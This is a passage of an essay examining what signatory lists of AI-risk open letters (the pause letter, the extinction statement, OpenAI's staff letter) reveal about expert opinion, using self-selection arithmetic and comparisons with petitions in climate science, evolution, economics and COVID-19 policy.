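Some signatories explained why they signed without saying how likely they thought extinction was. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, who runs a lab on safe robot learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described concerns ranging from near-term effects on minority groups to long-term catastrophe, although the statement mentions only extinction. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

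The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" also doesn't specify who or what would do the damage. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took it to imply an AI system acting on its own. They thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously were a more likely danger, and one that would arise much sooner. A signatory could have had either danger in mind.

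They also guessed that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would take a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This assumes that people act on their beliefs, but a lab's chief executive might think the danger is close and carry on because a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first. Schneier agreed with the guess about what signatories believed, but he is one of hundreds of signatories, and an unusual one.

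The organisers claimed fairly little on the signatories' behalf. The Center for AI Safety's short introduction said the statement was meant to show how many experts and public figures "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". Everyone quoted above fits this description, even Schneier. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went much further in its press release, calling for the same level of effort that the world had devoted to the risk of nuclear war. The signatories had not agreed to his interpretation of the statement.

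Signing the extinction statement is somewhat better evidence that someone took extinction seriously than signing the pause letter, because the statement contained little else to support. But it is no evidence that signers thought extinction was likely. Judging by the explanations they gave, "hundreds of experts say that AI could cause extinction" is a fair summary for most of them.

### Why people did not sign

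A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Altman declined to sign the pause letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail, but signed the extinction statement two months later. Hassabis did the same. He thought a six-month moratorium would not help, because the whole world, including China, would have to join and somebody would have to monitor it. He also feared that computer chips would keep improving during a much longer pause, so that many more people could build powerful systems once it ended, and the race would no longer be limited to the few leading labs that know one another.

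Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when it was safe to start again, and whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. But he could imagine supporting a pause, and thought that one major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might change his mind. By 31 May he had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety listed him under the University of Texas and didn't mention OpenAI, so he counts as an academic in the figures above.

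Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter for the opposite reason. He thought it asked for far too little, and he argued in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down the development of ever larger models entirely. The launch list doesn't distinguish him from someone who didn't sign because they think AI is harmless. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also declined, because he found the letter "deeply flawed". He was glad at the time that it existed but has since changed his mind. He explains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, falsely assuming that they all wanted that pause.

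#### People who put other risks first

Another group of critics thought that both texts drew attention to the wrong dangers. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed with the pause letter that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI. But in each case they thought that it described a speculative danger and ignored one that was already hurting people:

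- The letter warned of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried about people who trust wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
- The letter warned that machines might take over all jobs. They pointed to companies that used artists' work without paying for it.
- The letter warned of losing control of civilisation. They pointed to security holes that already let users extract confidential details about chatbots, and that could become more harmful as companies connect the chatbots to other software.

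They also doubted that a pause could work, because language models were becoming cheap to build and small enough to run on a laptop.

They did not necessarily dismiss long-term danger altogether. Techdirt reports that Narayanan called the letter's questions about machines replacing people "ridiculous", but it also quotes a tweet in which he called them "valid long-term concerns" and complained that people kept using them to divert attention from present harms. If a pollster had asked him whether AI might one day pose an extreme risk, he might well have said yes.

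People at the same institution also disagreed. Bengio signed both texts, but Lajoie and Sridhar, two core members of his own institute, Mila, criticized the extinction statement. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the AI scientists who had signed but did not understand their fear.

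LeCun is the best-known critic who rejected the worry itself. He agrees that AI will reach human level, but in a public debate with Bengio he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." On this view, extinction is not a priority because engineers will avoid the dangerous designs. Most people would assume that someone who didn't sign wasn't worried about extinction, and among the critics discussed here, that assumption fits LeCun best.

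#### Researchers whose work the letter cited

The pause letter cited 12 pieces of research, which may have made the cited researchers appear to support the letter. Reuters found four researchers who objected. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, wrote a well-known paper on the harms of language models, which is the letter's first citation. Mitchell said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. Max Tegmark replied that a citation meant only that the researchers endorsed the particular sentence, not the whole letter.

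The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued in a paper the letter cited that present-day AI could affect how people make decisions about nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. She did not think AI had to reach human-level intelligence to make these threats worse. She was worried about AI's part in existential risk but objected to how the letter used her work.

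According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed with one of the letter's main complaints, that the labs were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone was building a "digital mind". She worried instead about the concentration of power, damage to the supply of reliable information and the models' energy use. Several of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much the same worries. Winfield, who signed, was angry about the low pay and poor treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticized the letter, also complained that workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour.

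Some people never heard of the pause letter, and others may have agreed with part of it but said so only at work. The launch list includes no OpenAI staff, but Aaronson wrote the same week that many people at the company had discussed slowing down, and that some had forcefully argued for it. Other people don't sign public statements. Schneier ended his post on the extinction statement by writing that he should learn not to sign group statements, so he may be missing from later ones he agrees with.

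## How much can self-selection distort the picture?

Schneier may now refuse to sign even statements he agrees with, and people like him make any list shorter than it could have been. If they were equally common at universities, companies and labs, every sector's total would be too low by the same proportion, which would do little harm to comparisons. But they may be more common in one sector, and the organisers may also have approached one sector more thoroughly. Either can produce large differences in the numbers of signatures from groups whose members think alike.

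### The arithmetic

Someone who agrees with a statement appears on the list only if they also hear about it and decide to sign. If everyone who signs agrees, the number of names from a sector is the product of four quantities:

> names = size of the sector × share reached × share of those reached who agree × share of those agreeing who sign

"Reached" means a person saw the statement in time and knew they could sign it. The last share reflects any reason someone who agrees might not sign, such as having too much email or an employer who is nervous about it.

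Take two sectors of 1,000 people each, in which exactly the same proportion agree.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sector | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reached | 50%, or 500 | 10%, or 100 |
| Agree, among those reached | 40%, or 200 | 40%, or 40 |
| Sign, among those who agree | 30% | 10% |
| **Names on the list** | **60** | **4** |

Sector A has fifteen times as many signatories as sector B, though its members are no more likely to agree. The organisers reached five times as many people in sector A, and those who agreed were three times as likely to sign. Neither difference is especially large, but multiplied together they produce the fifteenfold gap.

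Self-selection can even reverse the order, so that the sector with less support supplies more names. Suppose two sectors have 1,000 members each. In the first, 90% agree with a statement, but the organisers reach only a fifth of the members, and 5% of those who agree and are reached sign it. The list will have nine names from that sector. In the second, only 10% agree, but the organisers reach 90% of the members, and half of those who agree and are reached sign. The list will have 45 names from that sector.

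The third quantity, the agreement rate among the people reached, equals the agreement rate of the whole sector only if the organisers reach people without regard to their opinions. Organisers who start with their own contacts are unlikely to do that. Suppose again that 400 people in a sector of 1,000 agree. If an organiser writes to 100 sympathetic acquaintances, 80 might agree and 40 might sign. If an organiser writes to all 1,000 and a tenth of the 400 sign, the result is also 40 names. A reader who sees only the names cannot tell which happened.

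Recruitment alone could explain a fifteenfold gap only if the combined difference in reach and willingness to sign was also fifteenfold. If that difference were fivefold at most, agreement rates among the people reached would have to differ at least threefold.

The same reasoning applies to the overlap between the two AI lists. Among the extinction statement's signatories, 6% of those at the four large companies had also signed the pause letter, compared with 31% of the others. If both groups had the same opinions about a pause, the others must have been about five times as likely to hear of the letter and be willing to sign it. Hearing of it can't explain much of that difference, since the letter was about the labs and was widely reported. Willingness could explain much more, especially since the letter asked the employers of some of the company signatories to stop work.

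### What a signing rate can establish

Without knowing how many people the organisers reached or how willing they were, one can still work out the lowest and highest agreement rates that fit a list. Suppose that *n* people in a group of *N* have signed, that all of them agree, and that *d* others have publicly said they disagree. Then:

> *n*/*N* ≤ agreement rate ≤ 1 − *d*/*N*

The signing rate is the minimum possible agreement rate. The maximum is close to 100%, because everyone who has said nothing might agree, and usually only a few people announce that they don't. If two people in each of the imaginary sectors had publicly rejected the statement, the agreement rate would be between 6% and 99.8% in sector A and between 0.4% and 99.8% in sector B. Both ranges include the true figure of 40%, but they also include almost every other possible figure.

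A list of signatories can show by itself that most of a group agrees only if more than half of the group signed it. It can show that one sector agrees more than another only if the minimum possible share of people who agree in the first sector is above the maximum possible share in the second, which requires many people in the second sector to have publicly objected.

Even the minimum is too high if some signatories disagree with what they signed. If 20 of sector A's 60 signatories had signed for other reasons, the minimum would fall from 6% to 4%. If nobody knew how many had done so, the minimum would be zero.

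The pause letter's signing rate is a reasonable minimum for the share of a group that thought companies were developing AI too fast, but signatories like Perilli make it a poor one for the share that supported a pause. Schneier's signature weakens the extinction statement's minimum in the same way, though he is only one person.

A list can also include people who never agreed to sign. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, had 105 signatories. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a study of how to counter such tactics, 12 of them denied having signed it. That count includes only the people who found out and complained.

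### A lab and a university

On 31 May 2023, the extinction statement had 15 signatories from OpenAI and 11 from the University of Toronto. These counts alone do not show that concern was slightly more common at OpenAI.

The OpenAI and Toronto totals include different kinds of people. The Center for AI Safety labelled ten of the OpenAI signatories as AI Scientists. The other five were Altman, Murati and three people who worked on policy or governance. Seven of the Toronto signatories had the label, and the rest were a law and policy scholar, a philosopher, an economist and a mathematician. The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore ten AI Scientists at OpenAI and seven at Toronto.

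Turning these into signing rates requires the number of AI researchers in each place who could have signed. The Center didn't give those numbers, so the sizes below are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the rates depend on them.

| If the group had | OpenAI's signing rate (10 names) | Toronto's signing rate (7 names) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 AI researchers | 20% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 200 | 5% | 3.5% |
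| 400 | 2.5% | 1.75% |

If the signatories meant what they signed, each percentage is a minimum for the share of people who agreed. The maximum is near 100% in every case.

OpenAI has ten signatories to Toronto's seven, but the signing rate was probably higher at Toronto. All seven Toronto signatories are professors, one of them emeritus, so the natural comparison group is Toronto's AI professors. OpenAI's rate was higher only if it had fewer than about 1.4 times as many AI researchers as Toronto had AI professors (ten divided by seven), and a company that trains frontier models probably had well over that many.

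That conclusion depends on who is counted. Including Toronto's doctoral students would make its group several times larger and might reverse the result, because hardly any students anywhere signed the statement. Leaving out Hinton and Grosse because of their company ties would give Toronto five names, and OpenAI would then have the higher signing rate if it had fewer than twice as many researchers as Toronto.

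Even with exact headcounts, we could not work out what share of each lab's researchers agreed with the statement. If OpenAI had 200 AI researchers, its signing rate would be 5%. If the Center reached all of them and everyone who agreed signed, only 5% agreed. If the Center reached half of them and a tenth of those who agreed signed, everyone it reached agreed. Roose did not report how many lab employees the Center reached.

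### Traces of personal networks

Some patterns in the extinction statement's list of signatories suggest how the request to sign it spread. The Center has not published a record of whom it contacted or who forwarded the statement to whom, so the account below is inferred from names, posts and the order of the list.

Toronto is the clearest case among AI researchers. Five of its seven AI Scientists have consecutive entries on the list of 31 May: Grosse, David Duvenaud, Daniel Roy, Chris Maddison and Florian Shkurti. The next entry is Jeff Clune, who worked in Vancouver but also had a post at the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto. Two more Toronto academics follow him, the economist Eva Vivalt and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Hinton, their best-known colleague, was one of the first people the Center showed the sentence to.

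Other universities with strong AI research have fewer names on the list. Berkeley and MIT each have five AI Scientists, Stanford has three, and Carnegie Mellon has one, Vincent Conitzer, who also had a post at Oxford. Carnegie Mellon has one of the largest groups of AI researchers at any university. Its professors may have been less worried than Toronto's, but it seems at least as likely that fewer of them got a message from a colleague asking them to sign.

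The scholars outside AI are also often grouped by field. Nine physicists and astronomers from seven universities appear in a row, from Priyamvada Natarajan at Yale to James Crutchfield at the University of California, Davis. Four more physicists appear together a little further down. Ten philosophers, six of whom have philosophy in their printed titles, appear together later, followed by seven entries, six of which mention psychology. These people mostly worked at different universities, so any network that connected them was probably made up of colleagues in the same discipline.

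But the Center partly decided the order of the list. It obviously put famous people first, and it may have grouped others by subject for tidiness. On its later, longer list, Tegan Maharaj of Toronto appears between Maddison and Shkurti, and Emanuel Adler, another Toronto professor, comes directly after Tsimerman. Neither Maharaj nor Adler was on the list of 31 May, so somebody seems to have inserted them next to their colleagues.

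But tidying does not explain everything. On the May list, Jason Wei of OpenAI and Ethan Perez of Anthropic appear between the nine physicists and the next two astronomers. Someone sorting by subject would presumably have kept the astronomers with the physicists. The later list also has five people from Duke University within eleven entries, and only one of them, the biomedical engineer Marc Sommer, had signed by 31 May. Most of the people listed around them are medical and biological researchers, but the Duke group includes a physicist, Berndt Mueller. An email sent around Duke would explain this better than sorting by subject.

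If colleagues did recruit one another, their signatures are not independent evidence. Signatures from seven professors at seven universities who each came across the statement on their own would be better evidence of what AI professors in general think than seven from one university, where one professor might have asked the other six. Recruitment wouldn't make the Toronto professors less sincere, but it would make their number a poor guide to how widely their opinion was shared elsewhere.

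### Signature lists in other fields

Climate scientists, economists, doctors and defenders of evolution have all argued over what lists of signatories show. Some of them found ways to recover part of the information these lists leave out.

#### Counting only people called Steve

Creationists in the United States had long circulated lists of scientists who doubted evolution. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, responded with Project Steve, which began as a joke. It is a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, may sign. Signatories also need a doctorate or the equivalent, according to NCSE's *Ten years of Project Steve*. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould.

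The name restriction lets NCSE estimate how many scientists would agree in total. About 1.6% of American men and 0.4% of American women have a suitable first name, or roughly 1% of the population, so each Steve stands for about a hundred scientists. NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the first 220 signatures implied that at least 22,000 scientists would agree. The 1,488 signatures collected by March 2023 would correspond to 148,800.

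This works because a person's first name has almost nothing to do with their opinion of evolution. Steves should be about as likely as other scientists to agree and to sign, and nobody has to collect a hundred thousand names. But the Steves still choose whether to sign, and NCSE did not ask all of them, which is why it says "at least". It first circulated the statement quietly to a limited number of people and planned to stop at 100 names. Then, according to a 2004 column, *Evolution-Touting Scientists Make Point With Steves List*, scientists told one another about it by email and many more volunteered. The Duke and Toronto names may reflect the same kind of spread.

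The estimate is probably too high. Its 1% rate comes from the general population, and Steves are probably more common among scientists with doctorates, because a larger share of them are men. If three-quarters of the relevant scientists were men, 1.3% would have a suitable name, and 1,488 signatures would represent about 114,000 people. If all of them were men, the figure would be 93,000. Both figures are still far larger than any creationist list. In April 2012, the mathematician David Bailey counted 840 names on the best-known one, run by the Discovery Institute. At NCSE's rate of 1%, about eight of them would be Steves, while Project Steve had 1,202.

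NCSE itself raises the obvious objection that science is not a vote. In *Project Steve*, the page introducing the project, Branch writes that NCSE could easily have collected thousands of ordinary signatures but did not want people to think that the longer list wins. NCSE's staff are also careful about what the Steves agreed to. The statement calls evolution vital to biology but leaves out geology, an omission that signatory Steve Semken pointed out too late for NCSE to fix. NCSE says it expects that the signatories would agree about geology, "but we unfortunately failed to ask."

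Nothing similar exists for AI researchers. An equivalent would have to count the researchers named Steve in each sector and, ideally, ask those who had not signed for their opinion, which would make it a small survey.

#### Checking the lists against surveys

Climate researchers did have surveys to compare their lists with. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) sorted researchers into two groups. The "convinced" had contributed to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed at least one of four statements calling for action. The "unconvinced" had signed statements doubting human-caused warming. The Journalist's Resource reports that there were 1,372 researchers in all, 908 of whom had published at least 20 papers on climate. Among the most actively published, 97–98% were in the convinced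 group, according to Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*.

Critics asked about scientists who had neither worked with the IPCC nor signed anything. In a reply on the blog RealClimate, Anderegg and colleagues conceded that their study could not show what these scientists thought. They wrote that some employers forbid staff to sign public statements, that some people refuse on principle, and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided." They pointed to two surveys that did not depend on signatures. In one, of 3,146 members of the American Geophysical Union, 97% of the actively publishing climate researchers said that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. The other found similar agreement among people who had published in climate journals.

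Other critics objected that the IPCC contributors had not signed a statement of belief, so counting them all as convinced assumed the answer. Anderegg and colleagues thought this was reasonable, because anyone who rejected the volume's main conclusion would probably have left. They also reported similar results when they left out IPCC authorship and used only the four statements. Only three of the 1,372 researchers were in both groups, and two of them had unwittingly added themselves to a statement they did not support. This mistake was rare, but it shows that professional scientists make it too.

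The signing rate in their reply is even more useful for judging the AI lists. Of the 619 IPCC contributors, 117 (19%) had signed one of the four statements and one had signed a sceptical statement. If about 97% of the contributors accepted human-caused warming, as surveys of similar researchers suggest, the signing rate was about a fifth of the agreement rate. Part of the gap is because the statements also recommended policies that some contributors may have disliked.

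The balance between the two kinds of statement was roughly accurate, though. Among the IPCC contributors who had signed a statement, 117 out of 118 were on the convinced side, close to the share in the surveys. The formula predicts this when people on each side are about equally likely to hear of a statement they agree with and to sign it. The comparison does not work when only one side has a statement to sign.

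The choice of lists also matters. *Links to source documents*, a page that describes the study's data, explains that several activist statements had too many signers to look up every name, so the study did not use them to decide whom to include. The study used signatures partly for convenience. Two climate scientists who wrote about it on RealClimate as Gavin and Eric noted that researchers use such substitutes because so few scientists answer surveys, and that the substitutes may not suit the question.

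#### People who sign again and again

Economists sign so many petitions that researchers can follow the same people from one to the next. In *Economist Petitions*, Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010) collected 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 petitions as increasing liberty, such as those against trade barriers, and 13 as reducing it, such as those for a higher minimum wage. The other seven fitted neither label.

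Very few people signed petitions both for and against liberty. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers reported that 589 economists had signed at least three of the petitions for liberty and 230 had signed at least three of those against it, with only one person in both groups. The 63 most active supporters of the petitions for liberty signed them 564 times in total and the opposing petitions five times.

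The people who had signed at least three petitions on one side were only about 14% of all those who signed either kind, and many economists signed nothing, so the petitions don't prove that economics is split into two camps. The researchers acknowledged this in their last line, where they qualified their conclusion about economists in general with "or at least those who like to sign petitions."

The main criticism concerned the labels. Peter Dorman, one of the most frequent signatories on the "liberty-reducing" side, answered with a post called "Confessions of a Serial Liberty Reducer". He granted that a minimum wage involves coercion but denied that the absence of coercion is the only kind of freedom. He wrote that the high minimum wage of his youth had left him free to try journalism and professional chess. David Henderson, one of the most frequent signatories on the other side, quoted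 him on Econlib (2010) but sided with the researchers on what liberty means. In the Cato summary, the researchers replied that they had only asked whether each petition supported or opposed restrictions on free enterprise, and had done so before they saw the results. That answers a charge of bias but not Dorman's objection to the definition.

In *Divided we stand*, Beyer and Pühringer (2019) avoided the labels by looking only at which petitions shared signatories. They gathered 77 petitions and presidential endorsements or anti-endorsements from 2008 to 2017, with 6,458 signatories, and expected to find a divide that matched the American party system. For most of the 77, more than 80% of the names also appeared on at least one of the others, so organisers were largely drawing on the same pool of willing people. The exceptions included a letter on the benefits of immigration, with 1,469 names,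 and one against Donald Trump, with 794. Most signatories of each had signed nothing else in the collection.

Beyer and Pühringer admitted that their signatories had selected themselves, but argued that they were still a considerable part of the profession. The American Economic Association had about 20,000 members, and 19,550 people worked as economists in the United States in 2017. Their 6,458 signatories equal about a third of either figure. That fraction overstates how much of the profession signed, because the names come from ten years of petitions and include foreigners, law professors and business people. A typical petition had only 135 signatories, equal to 0.7% of working economists.

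In 2014, a petition to raise the minimum wage to $10.10 an hour had 602 signatories, and a petition against an increase had 505. A journalist who saw only one petition could truthfully have written that more than 500 people, mostly economists, supported its position.

Surveys of economists can give a different impression from their petitions. Beyer and Pühringer describe a study by Gordon and Dahl, who found broad agreement and no sign of ideological camps in the answers of 51 economists at elite universities to policy questions. Other researchers later found an ideological dimension in the same answers, so the question isn't settled. But petitions probably exaggerate the division among economists, because those with strong political views have more reason to sign. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, had signed only once or twice. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Economists’ petitions*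 (2010) that he disliked signing, partly because he did not understand "the game I am playing" when he did.

#### Comparing the signatories' credentials

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used the signatory lists of two rival COVID-19 statements to argue about the signatories' standing. In autumn 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration proposed that governments concentrate on protecting people at high risk from the disease. The John Snow Memorandum replied that this might be impossible. Supporters of the memorandum often described the declaration as a fringe view among experts.

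Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, looked up the original signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum in a database of highly cited scientists, which mainly covers the top 2% of each field. He found 21 of the declaration's 47 signatories (45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%). But all 34 of the memorandum's signatories had personal Twitter accounts in April 2021, compared with 19 of the declaration's. Ten of the memorandum's signatories had more than 50,000 followers, compared with three of the declaration's. He suggested that the memorandum's advantage on social media had made it look like the dominant view.

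The best-known criticism is about Ioannidis's use of the "Kardashian index", which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number expected from their citations. The expected number is 43.3 × *C*^0.32, where *C* is the number of citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers, so one with 50,000 followers would score about 61. Orac (2022), a pseudonymous medical blogger, objected that the index was a satire on scientists' obsession with citation counts and that neither Ioannidis nor his reviewers had noticed.

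Ioannidis does not seem to have answered this directly. He had already acknowledged in his paper that the index had not kept up with the growth of social media and that neither citations nor followers measure scientific merit well. Later that year, in *Constructive and obsessive criticism in science*, Prasad and Ioannidis (2022) complained in general terms about critics who fixate on a few people and often lack technical expertise.

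For signature lists, the missing denominator matters more than the satire. Ioannidis showed that both documents had distinguished supporters, which refutes the claim that the declaration had none. He also suggested that the declaration's view might be the more common one among the most cited scientists. His data can't show that, because he did not know how many highly cited scientists had heard of each document or how many agreed with one and signed neither. Two years earlier, Ioannidis (2020) had argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth.

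His paper also shows how much the top of a list can differ from the rest. For each document, he drew 30 names at random from a longer list and removed the original signatories. Three of the remaining 26 for the declaration (about 12%) and two of the remaining 27 for the memorandum (about 7%) were highly cited, compared with nearly half of the original groups. The pause letter's list changes in a similar way further down.

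## How do employers and colleagues affect who signs?

People often decide whether to sign an open letter after seeing who else has signed, and employees may also consider how their bosses will react. These pressures can stop people who agree with a letter from signing it and lead people who disagree to sign. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social or professional pressure. An employee who privately rejects a letter but signs it to avoid standing out is falsifying a preference, while one who agrees but doesn't sign is usually just keeping quiet. Not signing comes closer to falsification when almost everyone else has signed, because colleagues will then take a missing name as a sign of disagreement.

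If some signatories disagree with the text, a group's signing rate has two parts:

> signing rate = (share who agree × share of them who sign) + (share who disagree × share of them who sign)

Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees agree with a statement and the other 600 disagree. If a tenth of those who agree sign and nobody else does, the list has 40 names from the lab. If the chief executive signs first and tells the staff, half of those who agree might sign, along with a fifth of those who disagree, for a total of 320. The lab's staff would look eight times as concerned, even though nobody had changed their mind and 120 of the signatories disagreed with the statement.

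### How much do other people's signatures matter?

In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) tested whether people are more willing to sign a petition when they know how many others have signed it. In the online study, 668 people considered six petitions on international issues such as cluster bombs, whaling and climate change. Participants showed they were willing to sign by entering their name, email and postal address. They could also give 20p of their fee to each cause.

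A control group of 173 people saw the petitions with no information about other signatories. The other 495 saw a number of signatures with each of the six petitions. Two petitions showed over a million, two showed between 100 and a million, and two showed fewer than 100. The researchers assigned these numbers at random, using totals from real petitions on the same issues that had drawn very different levels of support. For a petition on fair trade, some participants saw 17,800,244 signatures and others saw 25.

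The control group signed 61.5% of the petitions, while people who saw a number above a million signed 66.7%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.015). Low numbers reduced signing by about one percentage point and medium numbers raised it by about two, but neither effect was statistically significant. In separate analyses of each petition, high numbers had a significant effect only for climate change and fair trade.

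Neither AI list had close to a million names, so if these results carry over, the length of the lists persuaded few people to sign. But the experiment left out the pressures most likely to matter at work. Participants knew only how many strangers had signed, and no colleague or employer would find out whether they signed. Margetts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in hotels, where guests were 26% more likely to reuse their towels after reading that 75% of other guests had done so. The effect was larger when the message was about previous guests in the same room. People who share an office probably influence each other more than strangers who stayed in the same hotel room at different times.

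The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people have different thresholds for joining in. A few go first, and most wait until about 45% of the group has joined, after which the number rises steeply. Margetts and colleagues noted that no experiment had tested the 45% figure. Still, the idea helps to explain why a letter within one company can spread so much faster than a public statement. In May 2023, the extinction statement had 15 signatories at OpenAI, far below such a threshold, but a different letter there passed it six months later.

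### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", Silicon Republic reported. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

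The letter was about who should run the company, so it isn't evidence of what its signatories thought about AI risk. It is useful here because 97% of the staff at a frontier lab signed it, and some of the people involved later described how the staff came to sign.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, was one of the few who did not sign. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner mentioned pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent. OpenAI fired him the following spring. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said a lawyer had asked him beforehand whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board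 crisis.

Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that employees heard only two options, Altman's return or the destruction of the company. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that people had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were "really afraid". Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report for which several current and former employees were interviewed. Some said they had felt pressured to sign, and they also called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff.

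All three accounts have weaknesses. Toner was defending a decision that the letter had attacked, and in the same interview she accused Altman of lying to the board, as Fortune (2024) reports. Aschenbrenner was in dispute with the company. He says he was dismissed mainly for sending directors a memo on poor security, while OpenAI said he had leaked sensitive information, which he denies. Business Insider's sources were anonymous. But the three accounts come from people with different interests, and all describe pressure. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, and none of these reports includes a denial from the company.

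There is also evidence of real support. Sherwood News wrote in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content under the new board and that jobs there were still highly sought after. But Transformer reported that many of those who had refused to sign had left by then. Mowshowitz points out that they may have left because they disagreed with the company's direction, because colleagues made them unwelcome, or both.

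Money was another reason to sign. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. This employee had a selfish reason to sign but was not necessarily falsifying a preference, since someone protecting the value of their shares may sincerely want Altman back. But if the threat to leave for Microsoft was a bluff, many of the hundreds who signed did not intend to do what they threatened.

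#### How much pressure would it take?

If everyone who agreed with the letter signed it, the 23 people who didn't sign all opposed it. The total number of employees who privately opposed it also includes any who signed under pressure, so it depends on what share of opponents did so.

| Share of opponents who signed anyway | Total opponents | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23 | 97% |
| half | 46 | 94% |
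| 90% | 230 | 70% |
| 95% | 460 | 40% |

For half the staff to have privately opposed the letter, about 94% of those opponents would have had to sign it, or more if some of the 23 non-signers agreed with it but missed it. That would have taken a lot of pressure, even at a company where people feared the chief executive. Mowshowitz wrote that retaliation against people who refused would make the high approval figure "meaningless". This goes too far, because 747 signatures would be hard to get without substantial real support, but it would still be wrong to report that 97% of the staff wanted Altman back.

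### The price of criticising a former employer

In a May 2024 Vox article quoted by Simon Willison, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it later, could lose all the equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

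Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity, so he refused to sign. After Piper's report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it told former employees it did not intend to enforce the ban. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused.

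OpenAI still had some influence over people who had left. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report that in at least two share sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of stock, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, said that when the company released him from the agreement, he asked for permission before announcing it, because he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed.

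These terms probably had little effect on who signed the extinction statement, which criticises no company. The pause letter called on OpenAI and other labs to stop their most important work, so a former employee might reasonably have worried that signing it counted as disparagement. Current employees were not yet bound by the exit agreement, and many seem not to have known about it, in which case it could not have deterred them. One who resigned soon after Piper's report told colleagues that the news had left them "shocked and angered".

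Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought other pressures mattered more. She had signed the exit agreement but did not recall letting the risk of a financial penalty affect her decisions. She said that many researchers, herself included, had nonetheless felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle. She attributed this to promises of confidentiality, the labs' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. As examples of informal power, she said a lab might become less keen to collaborate with someone or make life harder for their friends on the staff. A list of signatories would not show any of these pressures.

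### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information public after other methods had failed. The letter lists dangers ranging from inequality to human extinction.

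Six of the thirteen did not give their names.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
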